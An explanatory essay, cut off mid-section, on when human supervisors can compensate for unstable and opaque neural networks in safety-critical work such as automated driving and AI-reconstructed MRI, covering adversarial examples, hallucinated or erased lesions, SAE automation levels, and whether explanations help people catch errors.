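# When human oversight can make up for unstable and opaque neural networks in safety-critical tasks

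## Neural networks, human supervisors and the argument for combining them

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "pedestrian" or a steering angle, through a very large number of simple calculations in successive layers. Engineers use these networks to steer cars and mark suspicious areas on medical scans. Such tasks are safety-critical, meaning that an error can directly injure or kill someone, and the networks do make errors. Manufacturers, hospitals and legislators commonly answer that a person will stay involved and catch them. How well this works depends at least as much on the person, and on what the person can see and do in the time available, as on the network.

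### How a network arrives at an answer

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, a layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b hold the weights, f is the simple function and h is the output passed to the next layer. For a photograph, the first x is the brightness of every pixel. A deep network is one with many layers.

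A training program sets a neural network's weights. They start at random values, so the outputs are useless at first. The program feeds in an example with a known answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with more examples, often millions of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers set the rules of training but do not design the behaviour that results, and that the trained network is a tangle of connections that people find very hard to understand.

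In the control program of a lift, an engineer can find the line that keeps the doors shut while the cabin moves. The code of a neural network contains no such line. It describes the layers and the training procedure, and could look much the same whether the network recognised tumours or traffic lights. What the network recognises depends on its weights, which may number in the billions. An engineer can run the network on a new input to see its output, but cannot predict that output by reading the code or the weights. Testing helps only as far as the tests resemble later use. Training pushes the network towards right answers on the training examples, but does not guarantee right answers on images from a different make of scanner or on roads after the first snow of the winter. Researchers call such a difference between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift.

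### Instability and opacity

Instability is the tendency of a network's output to change sharply or become wrong when the input changes slightly or comes from unfamiliar conditions. For example, a photograph that is brightened a little and re-saved as a compressed file looks the same to a person, but a model that answers questions about images can give a different answer. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) studies this effect for changes in exposure, blur and re-saving. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) measured how common it is on a multiple-choice test. Shifting or cropping the picture changed the answer at least once for 16 to 17% of images, overlaid text did so for about 24%, and across all the changes more than a third of images had at least one changed answer. Since the changes did not alter the picture's meaning, at least one of the two conflicting answers must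 have been wrong.

Such findings have some bearing on driving, because a camera on a moving car never takes quite the same picture twice. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a subtle camera movement by shifting images one pixel. This significantly changed how leading image models of the time internally represented about 40% of the test images. Their remedy brought the share of images on which a one-pixel shift could fool the models below 5%, but reduced accuracy by about 1%. Developers can therefore reduce instability, but none of these percentages applies directly to the network in a particular car or hospital. Attackers can also search for small changes that cause errors, known as adversarial examples.

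A neural network is opaque, or a "black box", in that its internal computation does not show a person why it produced a given output. Suppose a spam filter puts an email from the bank in the junk folder. If the filter runs on handwritten rules, someone can look up the rule responsible, perhaps one against messages that contain both a link and the word "urgent". If the filter is a neural network, the only record is a long series of multiplications, none of which obviously corresponds to a reason. The owner of the mailbox can see that this email is in the wrong folder but cannot tell which other emails the filter will misplace.

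Being able to follow a network's computation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for noticing its errors. But instability and opacity aggravate each other. Instability causes errors in cases where nobody expected them, and opacity prevents anyone from listing those cases in advance, so some of the checking has to happen while the system is running. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reach the same conclusion about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. They argue that testing before release cannot cover every possible failure, so someone has to judge the system's actions as they occur. They add that having an overseer does not by itself make the oversight reliable.

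### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces the idea to the study of supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process through sensors and motors while an operator receives information from it and occasionally reprograms it. The loop was originally a real circuit, since the sensors measured the results of the computer's actions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that a system that issues a decision about a person has no such feedback, and that people now use the phrase mainly to suggest safety without saying what the human does. The objection is fair, but the term is too widespread to abandon, and it becomes usable once one asks what happens if the person does nothing.

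Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build their definitions on that question. A human in the loop is a gate. The person approves, corrects or supplies the decision before it takes effect, and without that contribution no decision comes out. A human on the loop is a switch. The system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, and if the person does nothing the output goes ahead. The line between the two can look thin. An older scale of automation places a computer that acts once the human approves just one step below a computer that allows the human a limited time to veto, as if the second merely had a little more authority. For Baum and Laux the person's role has changed in kind between these steps. A distracted approver holds up the work, whereas a distracted holder of a veto lets the error through. (A gatekeeper who approves everything without looking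 lets it through as well, so the gate is no guarantee.)

With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the individual decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, describes this as appropriate where people lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well. One car can combine all these forms. In an example from Baum and Laux, the car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could step in. People may still set the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand, but they cannot correct it while it happens.

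The phrase has a second meaning in machine learning, where a "human in the loop" is often someone who labels data for training. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes the typical set-up, called active learning, in which the system selects the examples it is most uncertain about and a person supplies the right answers. Rahwan points out that anyone who marks an email as spam does a little of this work. The labels may well improve a later version of the network, but the labeller cannot stop an output that is about to take effect. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask whether a human in the loop is part of training or decision-making, since learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. From here on, the human in the loop is always someone who supervises a running system.

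### What oversight is supposed to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned somebody the role and trained them for it, so a bystander who happens to notice a fault does not count. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a hospital cannot show that its oversight works by counting the outputs its doctors have signed.

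Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. This requires situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the system and what is about to happen. Error detection means that a person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it, which is harder because the system may give no sign that anything is wrong. Synergy means that the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the pair performs better than either the person or the system alone.

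Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding. If the tool breaks down and a radiologist reads the scans instead, that is handover. If a radiologist notices a bleed that the tool missed, that is error detection. Synergy would require the radiologist to do this regularly without also dismissing many of the tool's correct warnings. When a manufacturer or a hospital promises "human oversight", it could mean any of these. Rahwan lists another purpose of oversight, which is to have someone who can answer for the harm. The legal duties based on that idea are a separate matter from whether the person can prevent the harm.

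### Who watches and who acts in an automated car

Driving has unusually exact terms for how people and automated systems divide the work. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot cope |
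|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready to take over |
| 4, high driving automation | System, within set limits | System | System |
| 5, full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

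The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, tells drivers in *Levels of Automation* that up to Level 2 "you drive, you monitor", even when the car steers, accelerates and brakes. Of the levels at which the driver must watch the road throughout, Level 2 leaves the driver's hands and feet the least to do. The car may not recognise some hazards, and it may not warn the driver when this happens. In the interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained that General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. She also rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus", since a driver either has to watch the road or does not.

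At Level 3 the person may look away but must respond to the car's request to take control. This transfer of control from system to person is called a takeover, even when the person starts it unprompted. Wendling added that a Level 3 car cannot sensibly hand over control in the middle of an emergency and has to deal with the urgent part itself first. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over. If it cannot continue, it must bring itself to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 cars can also pull onto the shoulder, but this is not guaranteed, for instance on a bridge that has no shoulder. Waymo's driverless taxis are the familiar example of Level 4, and Božović (2026) uses them as one in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can operate.

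In the terms used above, the driver at Level 2 is on the loop, the person at Level 3 is on call for a handover, and the passenger at Level 4 is out of the loop. The standard assigns these roles by the design of the feature, and SAE International notes that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. A level therefore describes what the person is supposed to do. Experiments and accident records are needed to show whether people can do it hour after hour.

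### The argument for human backup

The case for combining an unreliable network with a person is simple to state. The network will sometimes be wrong, nobody can say in advance when, but a person will catch the errors, so the combination is safe enough to use. The middle step carries nearly all the weight. It holds only as far as five conditions do:

1. The person can see the error from the information available. A radiologist who receives the network's verdict without the scan has nothing to check it against.
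2. The person does not fail on the same cases as the network. Thick fog can hide a pedestrian from the camera and the driver alike, and a second pair of eyes adds little if it goes blind at the same moment.
3. The person is attentive and skilled at that moment. An ability that the person had in training, or at the start of the shift, does not help unless it is still there when the error comes.
4. There is time to act. The person has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs.
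5. The person's interventions prevent more harm than they cause. People also overrule outputs that were right.

The first four conditions concern a particular error, and if any of them fails, that error is likely to go uncorrected. The last concerns the combined record of the person and the network over all cases, including those where the network was right and the person should have left its output unchanged.

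Checking a chest scan the day after a neural network has reported nothing suspicious is one of the easiest cases for human oversight. The doctor has time, the full image, the patient's history and perhaps an earlier scan for comparison, and can ask a colleague. If the hospital releases no report without a signature, the doctor can stop a wrong one, and an hour's delay will usually do no harm. But the doctor may still miss the lesion the network missed, since a small, faint shadow is hard for both to spot, and may look less closely after reading that the scan is clear. A doctor who sees disease where there is none may also send a healthy patient for a biopsy.

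A driver is in a Level 2 car on a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour, and the network has failed to register a broken-down lorry in the lane ahead. The driver serves as a switch between automated and manual control, so if the driver does nothing, the car drives on, covering about 33 metres every second. The lorry is in plain view, but the error is hard to spot because a car that is not going to brake looks at first just like one that is about to. Low sun may be dazzling the driver as well as the camera. The system may have driven faultlessly for the past hour, and the driver may be thinking about something else. Even a driver who reacts at once has to choose between braking and swerving without having planned for either, and swerving can put the car in the path of another in the next lane.

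## Instability and which errors a person can see

The first condition of the argument for human backup is that the person can see the error from the information available. Whether they can depends on how the network fails and what else they have to look at. The driver approaching the broken-down lorry can see it through the windscreen, whatever the network outputs, but a doctor examining an image that a network constructed may have no comparable view of the patient.

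### A definition of instability, and four ways to fail

Let x be an input, f(x) the network's output and d a change to the input. The network is unstable at x if some d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε makes ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ large, even though the right answer has hardly changed. The double bars denote size, and ε is the largest size allowed for d. In a photograph, the size of d is often measured by the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 1 allows every pixel to become one brightness step lighter or darker.

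Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, use this definition to search for instabilities. For a network that classifies images, the search is for the smallest d that changes the class. For a network that constructs images, it can be for the d, within a fixed limit, that distorts the output most. A classifier's output has to jump somewhere, because the answer to "is there a cat in the image?" is either yes or no. The jump is a fault only if it lies close to pictures that plainly show a cat. Constructing an image from a scanner's measurements requires no such jump, and stable methods for doing it exist.

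In an adversarial example, someone has chosen d to cause harm. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes black rectangles on a street sign that look harmless to a person but disrupt the car's detection of the sign. Natural corruptions such as glare, rain on the lens and sensor noise also alter the input, but nobody has chosen them to cause harm.

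Under distribution shift, the whole input is unfamiliar, so d need not be small. A network can also cause the shift through its own outputs. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) explains how this happens in networks that learn to steer from recordings of human drivers. During training, the network's outputs have no effect on the next picture, but on the road each output moves the car. A few slightly wrong outputs can take it towards the edge of the lane, a position that seldom appears in recordings of careful drivers.

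A network can also be wrong about an ordinary, unaltered input. Such plain errors may be more closely related to adversarial examples than they look. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved that, for any model on a simple artificial dataset, the rate of plain error limits how far away, on average, the nearest misclassified input can be. On that dataset, a network with even a few plain errors must therefore have errors close to many inputs that it gets right. The proof does not establish whether photographs of streets have the same geometry.

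### How tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier with a single layer, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels' brightness:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the classifier reports a stop sign whenever the score s is above zero. If four pixels have brightness 120, 80, 100 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 255, and weights 0.01, −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01, the score is 1.2 − 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.5. Darkening the first and third pixels by one step and lightening the other two by one step lowers the score by 0.01 per pixel, to 0.46, so the classifier still reports a stop sign.

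A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels. If every weight is again either 0.01 or −0.01, the same procedure lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. A picture that started with a score of 60 drops to −40, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign, although no pixel has changed by more than one step in 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, in general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on each pixel's change, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. The effect therefore grows with the size of the picture even when the limit on each pixel stays the same.

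If each pixel instead becomes one step lighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect on the score is only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

| Number of pixels | Change in score when every pixel moves in the harmful direction | Typical change in score when pixels move at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

A camera system can therefore work well in ordinary noise and still fail on a pattern designed to fool it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for a classifier of this kind with score s, moving every pixel in the harmful direction by 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights changes the score to −s. In the example, a shift of 2 × 60 / 100 = 1.2 brightness steps changes the score from 60 to −60.

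Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on real classifiers in 2014. A single-layer model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. People could still read the digits. In their demonstration with GoogLeNet, a deep network that recognised photographs, a change of about the smallest brightness step was enough to alter the answer.

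The example only partly explains instability in deep networks, because they are not simple sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined behaved in a markedly non-linear way even over the short distance between an image and its adversarial version. This non-linearity was stronger in the adversarial direction than in random ones, which contradicts the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. The worked example still proves that instability needs no unusual cause, since a plain sum with enough terms is already unstable.

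Developers also cannot count on ordinary training to remove instability. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, training a network of fixed design produces a classifier that is either inaccurate or unstable. Accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems, but this training does not find them.

### Visible and hidden errors

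The cause of an error matters less to a supervisor than whether they can see something that contradicts the network's output. An error is visible if the person can tell what is true without relying on the network. For example, a driver can recognise a stop sign even if stickers on it have caused the network to misclassify it. The error is hidden if the person sees only what the network has produced. Even a visible error can go unnoticed, because the driver still has to look at the sign and realise that the car is not slowing down.

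A supervisor is better placed to catch an error caused by a tiny change in the input if they can see the scene without the network. When an attacker alters the camera picture but not the street, the driver sees the street exactly as before, and the better the attacker conceals the change, the less it interferes with the driver's own view. Glare is different because it may also trouble the driver's eyes. If the person depends on the network for the view itself, the wrong result is the only sign of a change too small to notice.

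Whether a person can see an error therefore depends on how the work is arranged. If a network misses a tumour on a chest scan, a doctor who receives only the verdict can't see the error, but the hospital can make it visible by passing on the scan. This doesn't work if a network also produced the scan, because the tumour may be missing from the image.

### When a network makes the picture

Each measurement from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner is a weighted sum over a whole slice of tissue. A computer has to work backwards from many such sums to an image, a process called reconstruction. The scanner produces a list of measurements y = Ax + e, where x is the true image, A describes the measuring process and e is noise. Taking fewer measurements makes the scan faster, but then y has fewer numbers than x has pixels, so many different images fit the same measurements.

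Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum. A reading of 10 fits brightness values of 5 and 5, but it fits 9 and 1 just as well. A network trained mostly on images with even brightness will return 5 and 5. If a patient's true values are 9 and 1 because one pixel contains a small bright lesion, the network's image will be missing the lesion, yet it will match the measurement exactly and look normal.

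If the scanner also takes a second, very weak measurement, equal to one hundredth of the difference between the pixels, it reads 0 for the even image and 0.08 for the uneven one. A network that gets both images right must turn a difference of 0.08 in the measurement into a difference of 4 in each pixel, so noise of 0.08 is enough to make a lesion appear or disappear. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) proves more generally that a method is unstable if it accurately recovers two images that differ in a way the scanner barely registers, and that some inputs will then produce false positives and false negatives. A method that ignores the weak measurement is stable but misses the lesion every time.

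The best-known experiments on such failures used networks that are now outdated. In the published version of their study, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six reconstruction networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays. They searched for the tiny changes that did the most damage, added small but clearly visible details, and varied the number of measurements. Each time, they also ran an established mathematical method without a neural network on the same problem, to check whether the problem itself was at fault.

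In the first test, a program repeatedly adjusted a small change to the original image to increase the distortion in the reconstruction. For a network called Deep MRI, trained on heart scans, the largest change produced an image so distorted that a clinician could reject it. The smallest was invisible in the original and produced false features that Antun and colleagues describe as "hard to dismiss as nonphysical". The milder failure is therefore more dangerous, because a supervisor is less likely to catch it. The established method was unaffected.

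Another network, AUTOMAP, reconstructed a brain scan into which the researchers had inserted a small heart symbol. As they increased the disturbance to the measurements, the heart faded and then vanished. The damaged image had a graininess common in MRI, so a reader could easily have mistaken the damage for ordinary noise.

The second test used playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" as stand-ins for small tumours and other fine details. A CT network erased all of them, which is not very surprising because it was trained only on pictures of ellipses. An MRI network blurred them badly. Deep MRI, which had done poorly against tiny changes, preserved them well even though its training images contained no letters or card symbols, so a network's result on one test was a poor guide to its result on the other. The third test gave three of the networks more measurements than they were trained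 on, and their images became worse, whereas the established method improves with more data.

The 2019 version of the study left it to later statistical testing to determine how often this would happen to a patient. The published version includes a new experiment in which random noise, added to a harmful change, failed to remove the false features. Antun and colleagues infer that harmful changes form a region rather than isolated points, so the probability of hitting one is greater than zero. They do not estimate that probability, which could still be tiny in an image with very many pixels.

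### What a better network could and could not do

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, ask whether better training could solve the problem. They show that a good network can exist even when no training procedure can reliably find it. For any whole number K above 2, they construct a family of reconstruction problems for which accurate networks exist but training has limits. In the family for K = 3, no training procedure, even a randomized one, can produce a network correct to three digits with a probability above one half. A procedure for two correct digits exists, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough for it. One correct digit is attainable from a limited number of examples.

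These problems are well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data don't greatly change the true solutions. In a numerical check with K = 1, Colbrook and colleagues trained two types of network and fed them increasingly exact versions of the input. The errors stayed at about 0.26 and 0.30, above the 0.1 required for one correct digit.

This limits what training can guarantee in general, but it does not show that every MRI network must fail. The same work also shows that an algorithm can construct provably stable and accurate networks if the images have a certain simple structure and the scanner takes its measurements in a suitable pattern. Colbrook and colleagues call their networks FIRENETs and consider these conditions typical of MRI. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) also interprets the theory as separating problems that can be solved from those that can't.

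Stability alone would not reassure a radiologist, because a network that returns a blank image for every patient is perfectly stable. In a less extreme case, Colbrook and colleagues show that a fairly stable network trained on ellipses almost entirely washed out a detail absent from its training set. An earlier version of their paper, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, explains why adversarial training, which adds harmful changes to the training examples, can have this effect. If two different images give nearly the same measurements, the training penalises any sharp distinction between them, so the safest output is a compromise that does not match either image.

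### How robust current systems are

Adversarial training has reduced instability since it was introduced. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise hardly helped, as the worked example would suggest, because random changes tend to cancel out. The classifier's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was wrong. The 2026 multiple-choice test described earlier shows that ordinary image recognition is still unstable.

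Neural networks that reconstruct medical images are now in routine use. *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 studies of commercial tools, which typically make scans two to four times faster. Patients move less during a shorter scan, which prevents some faults in the image. Some tools also improve what doctors can see without shortening the scan. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* (2026) reconstructed the same raw breast MRI data with and without a neural network, and found that the network's images had less noise and structures that were easier to see. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared a newer neural reconstruction with an older one in 47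 patients and found the newer one better for detecting secondary brain tumours. Since both sets of images came from neural networks, the comparison cannot reveal a tumour that both had removed.

Haller and colleagues consider the worst-case tests of little relevance to patients. They argue that noise precisely tailored to a network is "vanishingly unlikely" in real life, and other work has found neural reconstructions fairly robust to it. They expect hallucinations, meaning invented lesions or the removal of real ones, to be rare at the usual two- to fourfold acceleration. In one series of images they reproduce, diseased areas disappeared mostly at acceleration above 24-fold.

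The objection is convincing for random noise, because tiny random changes mostly cancel. But a lesion can also vanish without tailored noise, because the shortened scan recorded too little about it. Haller and colleagues themselves present a patient whose conventional brain scan showed several probable micrometastases (very small secondary tumours). These seemed to have disappeared on a follow-up scan with a commercial acceleration tool, but a later conventional scan showed them again. A doctor with only the first two scans could have concluded that the treatment was working.

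The evidence on how often this happens is thin. Only 29% of the 93 studies clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions, while 94% had people judge the visual quality of the images. An image can look good and still be inaccurate. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the commercial tool Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of accelerated sequences, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, which are features with no counterpart in the body. Most artefacts do not look like disease, so this figure does not contradict the claim that false lesions are rare. In two patients, though, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, which the doctors ruled out by looking at other types of image from the same examination.

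Recent theory provides a way to partly measure the remaining uncertainty. Iagaru and colleagues consider all realistic images that fit a given measurement. In the two-pixel example, these might be (5, 5) and (9, 1). The distance between them indicates how wrong a reconstruction could be while still fitting the measurement. They prove that a method whose images are realistic and fit the measurements cannot insert a false detail above a certain size, which depends on the measuring process and on which images count as realistic. They also prove that sufficiently stable methods, and those that return only a narrow range of images, will transfer some small false details. Their algorithms estimate the unavoidable error for a particular scan without knowing the true image. A hospital could use this estimate to warn a radiologist that the data are insufficient to tell whether a faint spot is real.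 The estimate would be less helpful for a rare lesion unlike anything in the collection of realistic images.

### What the person must have besides the output

A plausible false image fools even an expert reader because experts find errors by comparison. Radiologists look for shapes that do not fit human anatomy, and for structures that appear on one slice or type of image but not on the others. Haller and colleagues expect these checks to expose many hallucinations, and they may well be right about invented lesions. A missing lesion is much harder to detect this way, because the healthy tissue shown in its place is anatomically correct. Readers cannot check the image directly against the raw measurements either, because nobody can recognise a tumour in a list of weighted sums. Another method must first turn the measurements into a second image.

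Condition 1 therefore requires a second source of information that does not depend on the same network. A driver usually has one for anything in plain view. Whether a radiologist has one depends partly on which product the hospital buys. Haller and colleagues distinguish tools that enhance a finished image, for which the radiologist can open the original beside it, from tools built into the scanner, for which the user often has no access to the input data. Even with the first kind, the radiologist can compare the result only with the fast, noisy original, not with the longer scan it replaced. When one tiny tumour would change a patient's treatment, the hospital can also run a conventional sequence for comparison, though this gives up some of the time saved. Without that sequence, extra reading time will not help the radiologist find a lesion that is missing from the image.

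## Opacity and whether explanations help people catch errors

Most relevant experiments do not support the assumption that people who can see why a neural network produced an output will notice when it is wrong. Many proposals for safer AI are based on this assumption and begin with making networks less opaque. However, a radiologist who has the original scan can compare it with a network's output without knowing how the network works.

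### What a supervisor might not know

Opacity can leave a supervisor without knowledge of a network's mechanism, the reason for a particular output, or the network's failure pattern. The mechanism is how the network generally gets from input to output, in steps a person could follow. The reason is what about a particular input led to its output. The failure pattern is the conditions in which the network tends to be wrong, and how often it is wrong.

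People can know when a system is likely to fail without understanding how it produces each output. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but makes mistakes in snow. Experienced photographers know this and override it there, even if they could not explain how the camera chose a particular setting.

Users may need to check a program's output even when they can understand how it works. Zhang and Hußmann (2021), in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, describe a program that sorts emails by a few simple rules about senders and keywords. The user can read every rule and work out why each message went into its folder, but still has to check the folders for mistakes because the rules only roughly capture what the user wants. By contrast, most drivers have little idea how their brakes work and do not care, because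 pressing the pedal reliably slows the car. Zhang and Hußmann conclude that the user's real problem is uncertainty about whether a given output is correct, and that opacity is only one of its causes.

Someone who can check an output directly therefore needs none of the three, but someone who cannot needs the failure pattern most, because it indicates which outputs to distrust. For example, a radiologist who knows that a tool rarely raises false alarms but often misses small lesions can accept its warnings and spend the time saved on scans it has cleared. The reason for a single output helps if that reason is plainly absurd. The mechanism is mainly useful to developers. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles and likewise found that developers need information about a model's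 internal operations, while end users need information about its results and behaviour.

Even a general warning can help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease with the help of a biased AI, and they took on less of its bias when warned about possible errors.

### Interpretable models or tested black boxes

Some researchers want to avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models, which developers keep simple or structured enough for a person to follow. One of her premises is that opacity often brings no gain in accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors. On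 data from one Florida county, a short list of if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. (COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, not because it is a neural network.)

Her other premise is that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced the model's calculation exactly, it would be an interpretable model and could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

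A supervisor can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would see this and could adjust for it, whereas a judge who sees only the score may wrongly assume it already includes the seriousness of the crime. Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

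Rudin's argument is weakest for images, because a single pixel of a scan, unlike age or number of arrests, means nothing by itself. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Her rule also leaves open what a hospital should do when the opaque model is better.

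The opposing view is that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and the way lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain after half a century of use. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. People who hold this view argue that hospitals should test a network on the exact task it will perform, as they would test a drug for a particular disease, and use it if it does better than the alternatives. They believe that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand would lead to more deaths.

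A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The training data showed the same pattern, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Those who favour interpretable models see this as a reason to use a model that lets doctors see and correct how asthma affects its predictions. Their opponents argue that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care.

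Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, answer the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and patients gain nothing from an accurate system that their doctors won't use. A stronger reply, at least for safety, is that the comparison with drugs fails because a network's error rate can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's illness. Such a network could appear highly accurate in a trial at hospitals that mostly use portable machines for their sickest patients.

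Testing is still indispensable, because no heatmap or list of rules can show how often a system is wrong. But a supervisor also needs to know where errors are likely. A radiologist who knows only that a tool is right 95% of the time cannot tell which of the next hundred reports are likely to be wrong. A test that lists errors separately by scanner, type of patient and size of lesion narrows this down.

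### How a heatmap is made

Developers often try to explain an opaque network's output after the network has produced it. A common method is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. If the input is an image, colouring the pixels by their scores produces a saliency map, also called a heatmap.

In the four-pixel stop-sign classifier from the previous section, the pixels contributed 1.2, −0.8, 1.0 and −0.9 to the score. A map of these contributions would highlight the first pixel most. Another common method, based on gradients, measures how much the score changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Here the score rises or falls by 0.01 whichever pixel is brightened, so a gradient map would show all four as equally important. Both maps describe the classifier correctly, but neither shows whether there is a stop sign in the picture.

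Explaining deep networks requires more elaborate methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the values in the previous layer, then repeats this backward through the network until it reaches the pixels. LIME changes or hides parts of the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP adds each feature to many combinations of the others and averages the changes in the output.

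Rudin objects that a heatmap shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network does with them. In one of her examples, the heatmap for classifying a photograph as a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one for classifying it as a flute. Heatmaps are more useful for exposing crude shortcuts, such as reliance on the word "portable". A developer can look for such patterns in hundreds of heatmaps before release, but a doctor deciding about one patient has only one.

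### What happened when people saw explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore have raised their accuracy, even if they understood nothing. So Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument.

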